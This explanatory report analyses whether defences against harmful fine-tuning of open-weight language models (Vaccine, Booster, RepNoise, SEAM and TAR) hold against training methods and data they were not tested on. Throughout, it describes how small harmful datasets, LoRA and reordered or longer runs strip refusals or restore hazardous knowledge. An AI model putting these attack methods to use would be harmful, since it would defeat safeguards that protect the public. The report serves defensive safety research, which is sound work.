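# Do defences against unwanted fine-tuning hold against training methods and domains they were not tested on?

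## Fine-tuning and the defences meant to block its misuse

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are set by training. The developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in some text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated many times. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model often used in research on this subject, has about seven billion weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and further train the model.

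These open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary models whose scores it had reached, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, as of 3 December 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In computer security skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

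Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer and more specific examples than the original training used. Most of it is harmless, and developers rely on it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Unwanted fine-tuning trains a released model for a use its developer meant to prevent. A fine-tuning defence is a change the developer makes to the model before release so that unwanted fine-tuning fails, takes more resources or ruins the model.

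### Why a few examples can undo a model's refusals

A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the response the trainer wants. Write θ for the weights and p(a | u; θ) for the probability that a model with those weights gives response a to prompt u. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning looks for weights that make the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log p(a | u; θ)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the examples. In other words, it makes the wanted responses as likely as it can. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a refusal from instructions for a burglary, so the procedure that installed the refusals will also remove them if somebody changes the examples.

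Fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests from outside the training data. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat, the version of Llama-2-7B with safety training, gave fully harmful answers to 0.3% of these requests. This rose to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.3% with fifty, and another fifty made no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service for less than $0.20, went from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still found this weakness three years later. In *TamperBench*, they tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one highly effective attack on every one of them.

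Part of the explanation is that safety training changes the start of a response most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its responses to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed little more than the opening words of its responses, and a token-by-token comparison of the base and chat models found the largest differences there.

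This helps explain the fine-tuning result. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal assigns a very low probability to the first tokens of a compliant answer. The loss on those tokens is therefore high and the gradient (the direction and size of the correction to the weights) is large, so the earliest updates mostly change the opening. Once the opening has changed, the rest of the answer follows much as it would have without safety training. In the same paper's test on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

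The depth of the safeguards depends on how the developer trained them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training recipe that suppresses unsafe tokens well into a response. Between token positions 20 and 100, mean suppression rose from 3.3 under a standard method to 9.0. Shallow safeguards also explain only how fine-tuning recovers abilities the model already had. Ten examples can stop a model from refusing to explain something it knows, but they can hardly teach it virology. For that reason, some defences try to remove knowledge instead of training refusals. They use a forget set, which is data whose content the defence should block, and a retain set, which is data on which the model should still perform well.

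Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains no harmful examples. In the 2023 experiments, one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of fully harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the first updates on an unrelated task may hardly touch the directions in weight space on which the safeguards depend, but the curvature of the loss gradually bends the path of training towards them. If that is right, inspecting the data is a poor way to predict which runs will damage the safeguards.

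### Methods and settings

Full fine-tuning lets every weight of the model change. It needs a lot of memory because the training software has to store a correction and some running averages for each weight, as well as the weight itself. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds only a small number of weights. Adapters, in the original sense, are small extra layers that the trainer inserts into the network and trains while the rest stays frozen. Prefix tuning reserves part of the model's input for trainable values. People also use "adapter" loosely for the small file of added weights that any parameter-efficient method produces.

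The commonest parameter-efficient method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A constant divided by r scales the product BA.

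Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 of its weights. Training only B and A at rank 16 involves 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the trainer can add BA to W₀ to get a model of the same shape and speed as the original.

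LoRA restricts what fine-tuning can change. At rank 16, its update to a matrix with a 4096-dimensional output can alter that output along at most 16 independent directions. This seems to matter little for ordinary tasks, since a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, but it may matter more for a defence. A model that withstands full fine-tuning may not withstand LoRA, even though full fine-tuning could make every change that LoRA can. A training run follows one path from its starting weights rather than searching all the weights it could reach, and the two methods take different paths.

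The path also depends on settings. In its simplest form, one update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where gₜ is the gradient and ηₜ the learning rate at update t. Each such update is a step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in a step. The batch is the group of examples from which the software computes one gradient, so a thousand examples in batches of ten make a hundred steps per pass through the data, and each full pass is an epoch. A schedule varies the learning rate over the run, often by raising it at the start and lowering it afterwards. The random seed fixes whatever the software leaves to chance, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of A.

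Trainers rarely know the best settings beforehand, so they search for them by trying many combinations, which is called a hyperparameter sweep. *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on making these sweeps more efficient, lists four settings to search for LoRA alone: learning rate, batch size, rank and scaling factor. Its learning rates span a factor of twenty, and its ranks run from 8 to 128. Testing every combination of five values for each setting would already take 625 runs, all with the same method on the same data.

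### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Who chooses these settings depends on how the developer offers the model. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that customers control only the data. The provider can filter the uploads, pick the algorithm and its settings, and repair the model afterwards. These measures can fail, as in the 2023 experiments, where OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. But a provider who finds a weakness can fix it for every later customer.

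In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer who publishes a model's weights commits to a fixed defence, and the attacker then examines the weights and chooses the data, objective, settings and length of training. Only defences that alter the model before release are useful in this setting. Methods that intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards need a central party that controls the process, as Hossain and colleagues point out, and a downloaded model has no such party.

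The two settings are easy to confuse in the literature because researchers have carried defences from one to the other. In the service setting, researchers usually assume that harmful examples make up a fraction of an otherwise ordinary dataset, and the survey by Huang and colleagues shows that harmfulness rises with that fraction. An attacker who has the weights faces no screening and has no reason to dilute the data. Good results against a dataset with one harmful example in ten therefore don't show whether a defence withstands the more obvious open-weight attack, which is training only on harmful examples. Open weights are the harder case for a defender, and most of the evidence on transfer concerns them.

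### Measuring whether an attack has worked

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. A model that agrees to every request but answers in gibberish is useless to an attacker, and some defences are designed to produce that outcome. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks that lower the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. This cut-off is a judgement, and it affects the results. When they relaxed it to 20%, the harmfulness they could reach went up, most noticeably for two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, some of the models that scored as very harmful had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

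Each experiment needs at least a post-attack score, which measures the model's harmfulness or restricted knowledge after a fine-tuning attack, and a measure of general ability.

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, consists of 313 forbidden requests in six categories and an automatic grader. The grader, itself a language model, decides whether a response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

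(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 or 0. A response that complies and earns 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with no usable content. Earlier graders often just looked for phrases of refusal, and that method was a poor guide to which attacks worked best: the correlation between its ranking of attacks and the human ranking was −0.39, against 0.90 for the small version of the StrongREJECT grader. The comparison used attacks through cleverly worded prompts, so applying the grader to fine-tuned models assumes that its accuracy carries over. Researchers also use the grader without the 313 requests. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, apply it to 1,000 questions from another collection, and two "StrongREJECT scores" may for that reason come from quite different tests.

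The other collection, BeaverTails, is a public set of questions and answers labelled by kind of harm, such as animal abuse or criminal activity. It is more a source of data than a test, and researchers can use it at several stages of an experiment. In one experiment in their survey, Huang and colleagues used BeaverTails for both the safety training and the harmful part of the attack data, and scored the outcome with a classifier from the same project. This is legitimate, but good results there are little evidence that a defence works against harms BeaverTails doesn't cover.

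HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests from the 2023 experiments, with 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 5, and the usual summary is the share of responses rated 5. A HEx-PHI rate of 50% therefore differs from a StrongREJECT score of 0.5, which is an average over all responses.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to help with harmful requests. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security are a proxy for expertise that would help someone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an average score of 25%. A defence that removes knowledge aims to lower the model's score to about that level and keep it there under attack.

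The standard test of general ability is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers 57 school and professional subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options. Such exams are a rough but apparently decent guide to whether a model remains useful to a criminal. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

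### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out what a successful defence would have to achieve. It calls a model "immunized" against a body of harmful data if the model meets four conditions, the last of them optional. Papers from late 2026 still use the term.

Resistance to harmful fine-tuning can be strong or weak. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a threshold φ, the maximum acceptable harmfulness. Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ at every step of harmful training, however many steps the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance means that the model may eventually cross the threshold, but the defender tries to make this take as many steps as possible, so that the attack exceeds the attacker's budget. A finite experiment can refute strong resistance but cannot establish it. Experiments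 measure only weak resistance, up to the number of steps at which the researchers stopped.

Stability requires that the defended model perform about as well as the undefended one on harmless tasks. Without it, a developer could meet the resistance condition by releasing a broken model.

Generalisation requires a defence built with one set of harmful samples to resist training on a separate set, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation covers sets from the same domain, such as different samples of toxic text. Cross-domain generalisation covers sets from different domains, such as when the defender prepares with toxic text and the attacker trains on answers to harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues consider it an open question how much cross-domain generalisation is realistic to expect.

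Trainability, the optional condition, is met when the defended model can still learn harmless tasks in roughly as many steps as an undefended one. The paper includes this condition because a model that nobody can fine-tune, though safe from this attack, would give many people with innocent purposes a reason to break the defence.

The conditions do not establish what testing a defence against one training method shows about its resistance to another. The paper defines generalisation only in terms of data. The training method enters through resistance, but the formulas for resistance assume supervised fine-tuning on the loss given earlier, and the paper explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and direct editing of weights. Its practical advice goes somewhat further, recommending tests with learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to wreck it, as well as large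 datasets, many epochs and attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. It describes batch size, optimiser and the remaining settings as harder to specify and leaves them to later work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) does assume that the attacker controls the settings, within a limited training budget, so the field acknowledges that attackers choose how to train.

### From tested attacks to untested ones

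That question can be put exactly. Let a stand for one complete fine-tuning run, including its method, data, objective, settings, length and seed. The threat model, a statement of what the attacker has, knows and can do, determines a set 𝒜 of possible runs. The researchers have tried some of them, the set S. Write H(a) for the post-attack score after run a, C(a) for the model's general ability after it, and C₀ for its ability before. The attack succeeds if

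H(a) > φ and C(a) ≥ (1 − δ)C₀

where δ is the loss of ability an attacker will tolerate, 10% in the main results of Hossain and colleagues. Suppose no run in S succeeds. What follows for the runs in 𝒜 that nobody tried?

Taken alone, nothing does. An attacker needs only one run that works, so the quantity of interest is the highest H among all the runs in 𝒜 that keep the model capable. S is a part of 𝒜, and the highest score in a part cannot exceed the highest score in the whole:

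max H over S ≤ max H over 𝒜

A test result is therefore a lower bound on how bad the worst case could be. Further tests can raise that bound, but they never establish an upper bound. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on each model, with forty trials of the settings for each kind. Those 360 runs per model are still a small sample of what a person with the weights could do.

Inferring a ceiling requires a further assumption about how runs relate to one another. It could be that S contains an attack at least as strong as any other in 𝒜, or that H changes little when the run changes little, in which case no run would give an H far from the values measured on a well-spread S. Such an assumption may hold for one kind of change and fail for another. For example, resistance might hold under a new random seed but fail under a new method. Transfer is the extent to which resistance shown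 against one kind of fine-tuning holds against another, and it has to be measured separately for each kind of change.

Some runs in S are better evidence about transfer than others. Many defenders build their defences using simulated attacks, which are fine-tuning runs or approximations of them. Resisting these attacks is weaker evidence of transfer because the defence was built to resist them. A held-out attack is a run used only for testing, of a kind the defence was not built against, so it tests transfer more directly. If it succeeds, the claim about 𝒜 is false, but the narrower claim about S stands and may still be useful to a developer who wants to make misuse slower or more expensive.

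## How defences build in assumptions about future fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to finish the defence before anyone attacks it, and so has to train it against a stand-in for the attack, such as a perturbation of the weights, a short fine-tuning run or a collection of harmful text. Each stand-in is a guess about which runs in 𝒜 an attacker will choose, and it shapes the loss that the developer minimises.

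Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences published since 2023 and found that they use four kinds of loss function, which they call templates. Six of the defences train for stability under bounded changes, five train against a simulated attack, two tie harmful learning to a decline in general ability, and one, RepNoise, removes harmful information. The remaining defence, KT-IPA, combines removal with simulated attacks.

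All four templates start from an alignment loss,

L_align(θ) = L_refuse(θ) + L_general(θ)

where L_refuse is the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests and L_general is its loss on ordinary tasks. A separate quantity, L_harm, is the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker tries to lower. The templates tidy up the published methods somewhat. Zloczower and colleagues write that every defence they surveyed includes L_general, but the original losses of Vaccine, Booster and SEAM have no separate term for it. The formulas are more useful for comparing how each defence represents the attacker.

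### Stability under bounded changes

One way to prepare for an unknown attack is to assume only that it will not move the model very far. The template is

max L_align(θ + ε) + λL_general(θ)

where the maximum runs over every change ε in a set that the developer chooses, and the constant λ sets the weight of the last term. Training looks for the permitted change that does the most damage to the model's good behaviour, then adjusts θ so that this change does less. The change can apply to the weights or to the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

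The defence in *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) works on activations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary classification task mixed with harmful examples, and found that a larger share of harmful examples moved the activations on refusal data further. They conjecture that this drift breaks the refusals. If a layer turns an input x into Wx, and fine-tuning changes the matrix W by V, the output becomes Wx + Vx, and Vx is the drift. A developer can therefore simulate an attack by adding a vector to the activations, without any fine-tuning or harmful answers.

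Each training step passes through the model twice. The first pass finds the direction in which a change to the activations would raise the refusal loss fastest, and scales it to a fixed length ρ:

ε = ρ∇L_refuse / ‖∇L_refuse‖

The gradient here is taken with respect to the activations of all layers together. The second pass adds ε to the activations and updates the weights to lower the resulting loss.

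This loss does not depend on the attacker's data, method or settings, so Vaccine should work while the drift is small and stop working when it is large, whatever caused the drift. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later compared Vaccine with ordinary safety training, using attack data that was 10% harmful. With 500 examples in total, 4.5% of answers were unsafe with Vaccine, against 13.6% with ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 73.8% and 75.3%, so Vaccine's protection was almost gone.

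However, the length ρ does not seem to set the limit of the protection. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested Vaccine with ρ set to 1 and to 10. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, both versions scored 0.28 after a weak attack with 1,000 harmful examples, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. After 10,000 examples, they scored 0.73 and 0.72, compared with 0.74. Rehearsing disturbances ten times as large gave no extra resistance. Either real fine-tuning moves the activations in directions that the rehearsal misses, or the model cannot learn to withstand disturbances of that size.

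### Removal of harmful information

A developer can instead try to leave the attacker with less to recover. The template is

L_align(θ) − βL_harm(θ) + αR(θ)

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers. R penalises useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces, and α and β are constants.

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, has a term for each of these jobs: one keeps the loss on harmless text low, one raises the loss on harmful text, and one pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. In the theory behind it, the noise term is

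KL(p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I))

where p(Z | X) is the distribution of activations Z given harmful text X, N(0, I) is standard Gaussian noise, and KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the activations had the same random distribution whatever the text, later layers could learn nothing about the text from them. In practice, Rosati and colleagues use a different measure of distance, which is easier to estimate from samples, and apply it layer by layer.

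The defence built by Rosati and colleagues depends mainly on its noise term. After an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate they tried, a model trained without the noise term scored 0.70 for harmfulness, while one trained with the full defence scored 0.12. Training that only raised the loss on harmful answers mostly changed the last layers and left the earlier activations intact, so an attacker could quickly use them again. The defence was also weaker when they froze the first ten layers while building it. A weak attack then brought harmfulness to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when all layers could change.

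Defences that follow this template should transfer well across training methods, because if the information is gone, an attacker has to teach it to the model again, whether by full fine-tuning, LoRA or anything else. They should transfer much less well across data, because the developer's harmful dataset determines what training removes. Consistent with this, Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise withstood kinds of harm that they had left out of its training, but only within the same dataset.

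The prediction about methods depends on the information being gone, and the evidence for that is mixed. After RepNoise, a simple classifier using the model's activations was worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless text, which suggests that some of the information was gone. But the two kinds of text remained separable along one of the main directions in which the activations varied, and Rosati and colleagues report that stronger attacks with a thorough search of settings can still succeed. Zloczower and colleagues did not test a defence of this kind, so their experiments don't test the prediction.

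### Training against a simulated attack

The most direct stand-in for fine-tuning is fine-tuning. The template is

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

SimAttack produces the weights θ′ that the model would have after an attack, and R penalises whatever the developer does not want in the attacked model. R can be high when that model complies with harmful requests, or when it is still useful. CTRAP penalises usefulness by taking one simulated harmful step and training the resulting model to print a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.

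Booster also simulates a single step. Its loss is

L_refuse(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − αu)]

where u is the harmful gradient scaled to length 1 and α is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. For a small α it is roughly α‖∇L_harm(θ)‖, so Booster looks for weights at which the harmful gradient is small and the attacker's first step achieves little.

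This works only if the simulation resembles the attack in some respects. Huang and colleagues measured 8.3% unsafe answers after their standard attack with α at 0.1, but 72.4% with α at 0.5. They attribute the higher figure to unstable training and to a simulated step too large to imitate a real one. The share of unsafe answers also fell from 54.0% to 5.1% when the simulation used 50 harmful examples instead of 20.

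Fifty examples is encouragingly few, but the simulated and real attacks drew their harmful examples from the same dataset, BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues also used LoRA both to build the defence and to attack it. Their results therefore only measure how well the defence transfers to new examples of a familiar kind. Even for those examples, a small gradient at the released weights gives little assurance that the gradient will still be small several hundred steps later. When they raised the attack data from 500 to 2,500 examples, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.8% to 50.9%, though this was still well below the 75.3% they found with ordinary safety training.

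Under this template, resistance should be strongest against fine-tuning runs like the simulated ones and should weaken as the attacker changes the method, data or length of training. The formula does not determine how quickly it weakens, so a developer may hope that varied simulations will teach the model more general resistance.

### Tying harmful learning to a loss of general ability

A developer might accept that harmful training will succeed, and try to make it ruin the model. The template adds a coupling term to the alignment loss:

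L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

In SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, the coupling term is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_harm on harmful examples and g_general on ordinary ones. Cosine similarity runs from 1, when two vectors point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size η along the harmful gradient changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately

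−η(g_harm · g_general)

If the gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the change in loss is positive and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. Minimising the similarity directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the necessary quantity by shifting the weights slightly and comparing the gradients before and after.

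A short attack might finish before the damage to the model builds up. SEAM therefore also raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more training steps. A further term trains the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks leave the model harmless and strong ones make it collapse, which would leave an attacker with no good choice of settings.

SEAM's coupling concerns a gradient direction rather than a particular training run, so it should transfer to any method that follows the harmful gradient, but common methods follow that gradient only loosely. AdamW, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), rescales each weight's update separately, and LoRA confines the update to a small part of the weight space. Two gradients that are only partly opposed in the full space may not be opposed within that part. Wang and colleagues included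 LoRA attacks in their tests because they assume an attacker who holds the weights and can choose the method, optimiser and learning rate.

An attacker can also mix ordinary examples into the training data, so that the updates no longer follow the harmful gradient alone. The loss shapes the gradients only at the released weights, so the opposition may fade as training moves the model away from them.

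Zloczower and colleagues make this last point about all four templates. Each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release, so they expect it to weaken under continued training. Their own experiments mostly support this. But a loss function only shows what the developer trained for, and neural networks often perform well in conditions they weren't trained on. Testing is therefore needed to find out how well a defence holds against attacks it didn't simulate, and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) has one of the most detailed records of such tests.

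### How TAR works

TAR descends from a method for much smaller models. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task while staying good at desired ones. Their algorithm, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), is based on meta-learning, in which a developer adjusts a model's starting weights according to the effects of further training. The usual aim is for the model to learn new tasks quickly, but MLAC makes it learn the harmful task slowly by simulating several steps of adaptation and keeping the simulated attacker's loss high. The paper used MLAC to block a text classifier from learning to predict gender.

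Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights. They mainly wanted to keep the model from relearning hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

TAR first applies a safeguard that does not need to withstand any attack. For the knowledge experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned a fixed random vector to each token and trained the model's activations on hazardous text to align with these vectors. This lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

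The second phase makes the safeguard harder to remove. It consists of 750 rounds, each of which goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, the software runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. This is the inner run.
2. It takes the weights at several points along the run and computes a tamper-resistance loss L_TR for each, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
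3. It computes a retain loss at θ, to protect general ability.
4. It discards the attacked weights and makes one update to θ that lowers both losses. This is the outer update.

The objective is

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs weight the terms. The retain loss adds the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations at the start of the second phase. Its purpose is to keep the model's internal processing of harmless text roughly where it was.

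The outer update poses a difficulty. TAR needs to know how a small change in θ would affect the loss after the attack, but 64 updates lie in between. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + d(θ), where d(θ) is the total movement during the run. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

(I + J)ᵀ∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and J describes how the attacker's movement would change if the starting weights changed. For a model with billions of weights, J is far too expensive to compute. TAR uses a straight-through approximation, which sets J to zero: it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Booster makes the same simplification for its single step. The update thus takes account of where the attack ended, but ignores the fact that a different starting point would have sent it along a different path.

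### Why TAR uses an entropy loss

L_TR could be the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC. The attacker minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p(correct token) for each token, so the defender would try to increase it. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so increasing it can make training diverge. The model also learned to produce a very large loss in the first few steps of the simulated attack while the loss at later steps stayed low, so the defence would have delayed an attacker by only those first few steps.

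They had more success maximising entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. Entropy is greatest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76, and at that point the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76 whichever token is correct.

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose the model gives 97% probability to a wrong token and 1% to each of the others, including the correct one. The cross-entropy is 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.17. If the model instead gives 25% to each token, both are 1.39. A defender who maximises cross-entropy will therefore prefer the first distribution, while one who maximises entropy will prefer the second.

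Confident mistakes are probably easier for an attacker to correct, for the same reason that confident refusals are. Under the entropy loss, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the inner run. A cap on the loss cannot fully explain the difference from the cross-entropy version, which was also capped in this comparison.

Tamirisa and colleagues' adaptation of MLAC to Llama-3, which also used a capped cross-entropy loss, provides further support. After the biology attacks, it averaged 50.6% on WMDP, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and it had lost more general ability than TAR before the attacks. This compares TAR with their version of MLAC rather than with the original.

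### What TAR trained against and what it faced

For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used six simulated attacks to build TAR and 26 attacks to test it. The test attacks differ from the simulated ones most in length and least in data. "Pile biology" in the table means passages on cell biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

| | Six simulated attacks | 26 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
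| Method | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning in 24, LoRA in 2 |
| Steps | 64 | 500 |
| Optimisers | One | Four |
| Learning rates | Two | The same two and a lower one |
| Batch sizes | One | Three |
| Data | Pile biology in 2, another biology collection in 2, harmless text and then Pile biology in 2 | Pile biology in 20, harmless text in 2, both in 2, an unseen biosecurity collection in 2 |

TAR did far better on these tests than the four other defences in the main comparison. Average accuracy on the biology questions after an attack was 35.2% for TAR and between 61.3% and 66.0% for the others. Guessing gives 25%, and the attacked TAR model's lead over guessing was on average about 22% of the undefended model's lead. In chemistry, TAR averaged 27.1% after attack, against 47.8% for the undefended model, and in computer security it averaged 28.6% against 46.4%. Tamirisa and colleagues had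 no unseen dataset of similar quality for those two subjects, so all 24 attacks there used the kind of text used in TAR's training.

These results are good evidence that TAR's protection transfers to longer runs and to some changes of optimiser and batch size. They are much weaker evidence for transfer to new methods or new data, because only two of the 26 runs used LoRA and only two used unseen hazardous text. TAR was less dependable under LoRA and at some unfamiliar learning rates.

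The average also does not show the worst case. In a hypothetical example, if 23 attacks had left the model at 30.5% and three had restored all of its knowledge, the average would still have been about 35%. A low average can therefore include attacks that succeed completely. It also depends on which attacks are tested. Adding twenty more variations on an attack that TAR already resists would have lowered the average without making the model any safer.

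Before any attack, TAR lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, a measure of general ability, from 67.3% to 54.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the weight of the tamper-resistance term to a quarter of its original value, MMLU accuracy was 62.5%, but average WMDP accuracy after attack rose to 39.9%. Both models are far from meeting the stability condition.

Attacks that failed to raise biology accuracy also left the model's general accuracy low, so in practice TAR partly resembles the self-destruction defences. That damage is also a risk for innocent users whose data happens to contain some of the restricted biology. TAR still allowed useful fine-tuning on economics data, which clearly contained none of that biology. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

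### Transfer or a longer list?

Two of the six simulated attacks were on the list because an earlier version of TAR had failed without them. In these attacks, the run trains on harmless text first and on biology afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR with and without them and compared the results:

| Average WMDP biology accuracy after attack | Without the added attacks | With the added attacks |
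|---|---|---|
| The two tests that combine harmless text and biology | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 tests | 44.9% | 35.2% |

They present this as proof that a developer can patch particular weaknesses. It could also mean that TAR resists little beyond the attacks it was trained against.

More than three-quarters of the total improvement was on attacks other than the kind the patch was for. The average fell by 9.7 points across 26 tests, which amounts to about 252 points in total. The two combined tests fell by 29 points each, accounting for 58 of those points. The other 24 tests therefore fell by about 8 points on average, from roughly 43.8% to 35.7%.

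The combined tests also differed from the simulated attacks. They lasted 500 steps instead of 64 and, according to the paper's appendix, reversed the order, with biology first and harmless text afterwards. So the patch transferred to a rearranged version of the added attack and to other attacks on the list.

However, the benefit transferred mostly to tests that resembled the simulated attacks. Of the other 24 tests, 20 used the same Pile biology text as the simulated attacks, and 18 of those 20 were full fine-tuning. The published averages do not show whether the LoRA runs or the runs on unseen biosecurity text also improved. The experiment also has no control to separate the effect of this particular attack from the effect of more variety. Adding two simulated attacks of another kind might have improved results on the 24 tests just as much.

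The column without the patch better indicates how TAR would hold up against an attack that its developer has not thought of. That version had already been trained against full fine-tuning on two biology collections at two learning rates. When the attacker changed what they trained on and when, accuracy rose to 58.7%, restoring about three-quarters of the undefended model's advantage over guessing, so the defence failed against an attack held out of its training. The patched version was trained against that attack, so its result no longer shows whether TAR resists attacks it has not seen.

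Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the final 26 tests early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of the defence. This is a sensible way to improve it, and it makes the tests harder than a list made in advance. But the final version is the one that withstood those attacks, so it probably scores better on them than it would on equally strong attacks that nobody had tried. An independent team using a new set of attacks would give a fairer estimate.

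The same paper's experiment on refusals used different data to build and test the defence. The simulated attacks used to build it trained on harmful answers from an Anthropic dataset, and the five test attacks trained on a separate collection of 541 harmful exchanges. For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues used a preference loss, which is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer. After the test attacks, adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. This 8.6-point improvement is much smaller than the 35 points by which TAR lowered biology accuracy.

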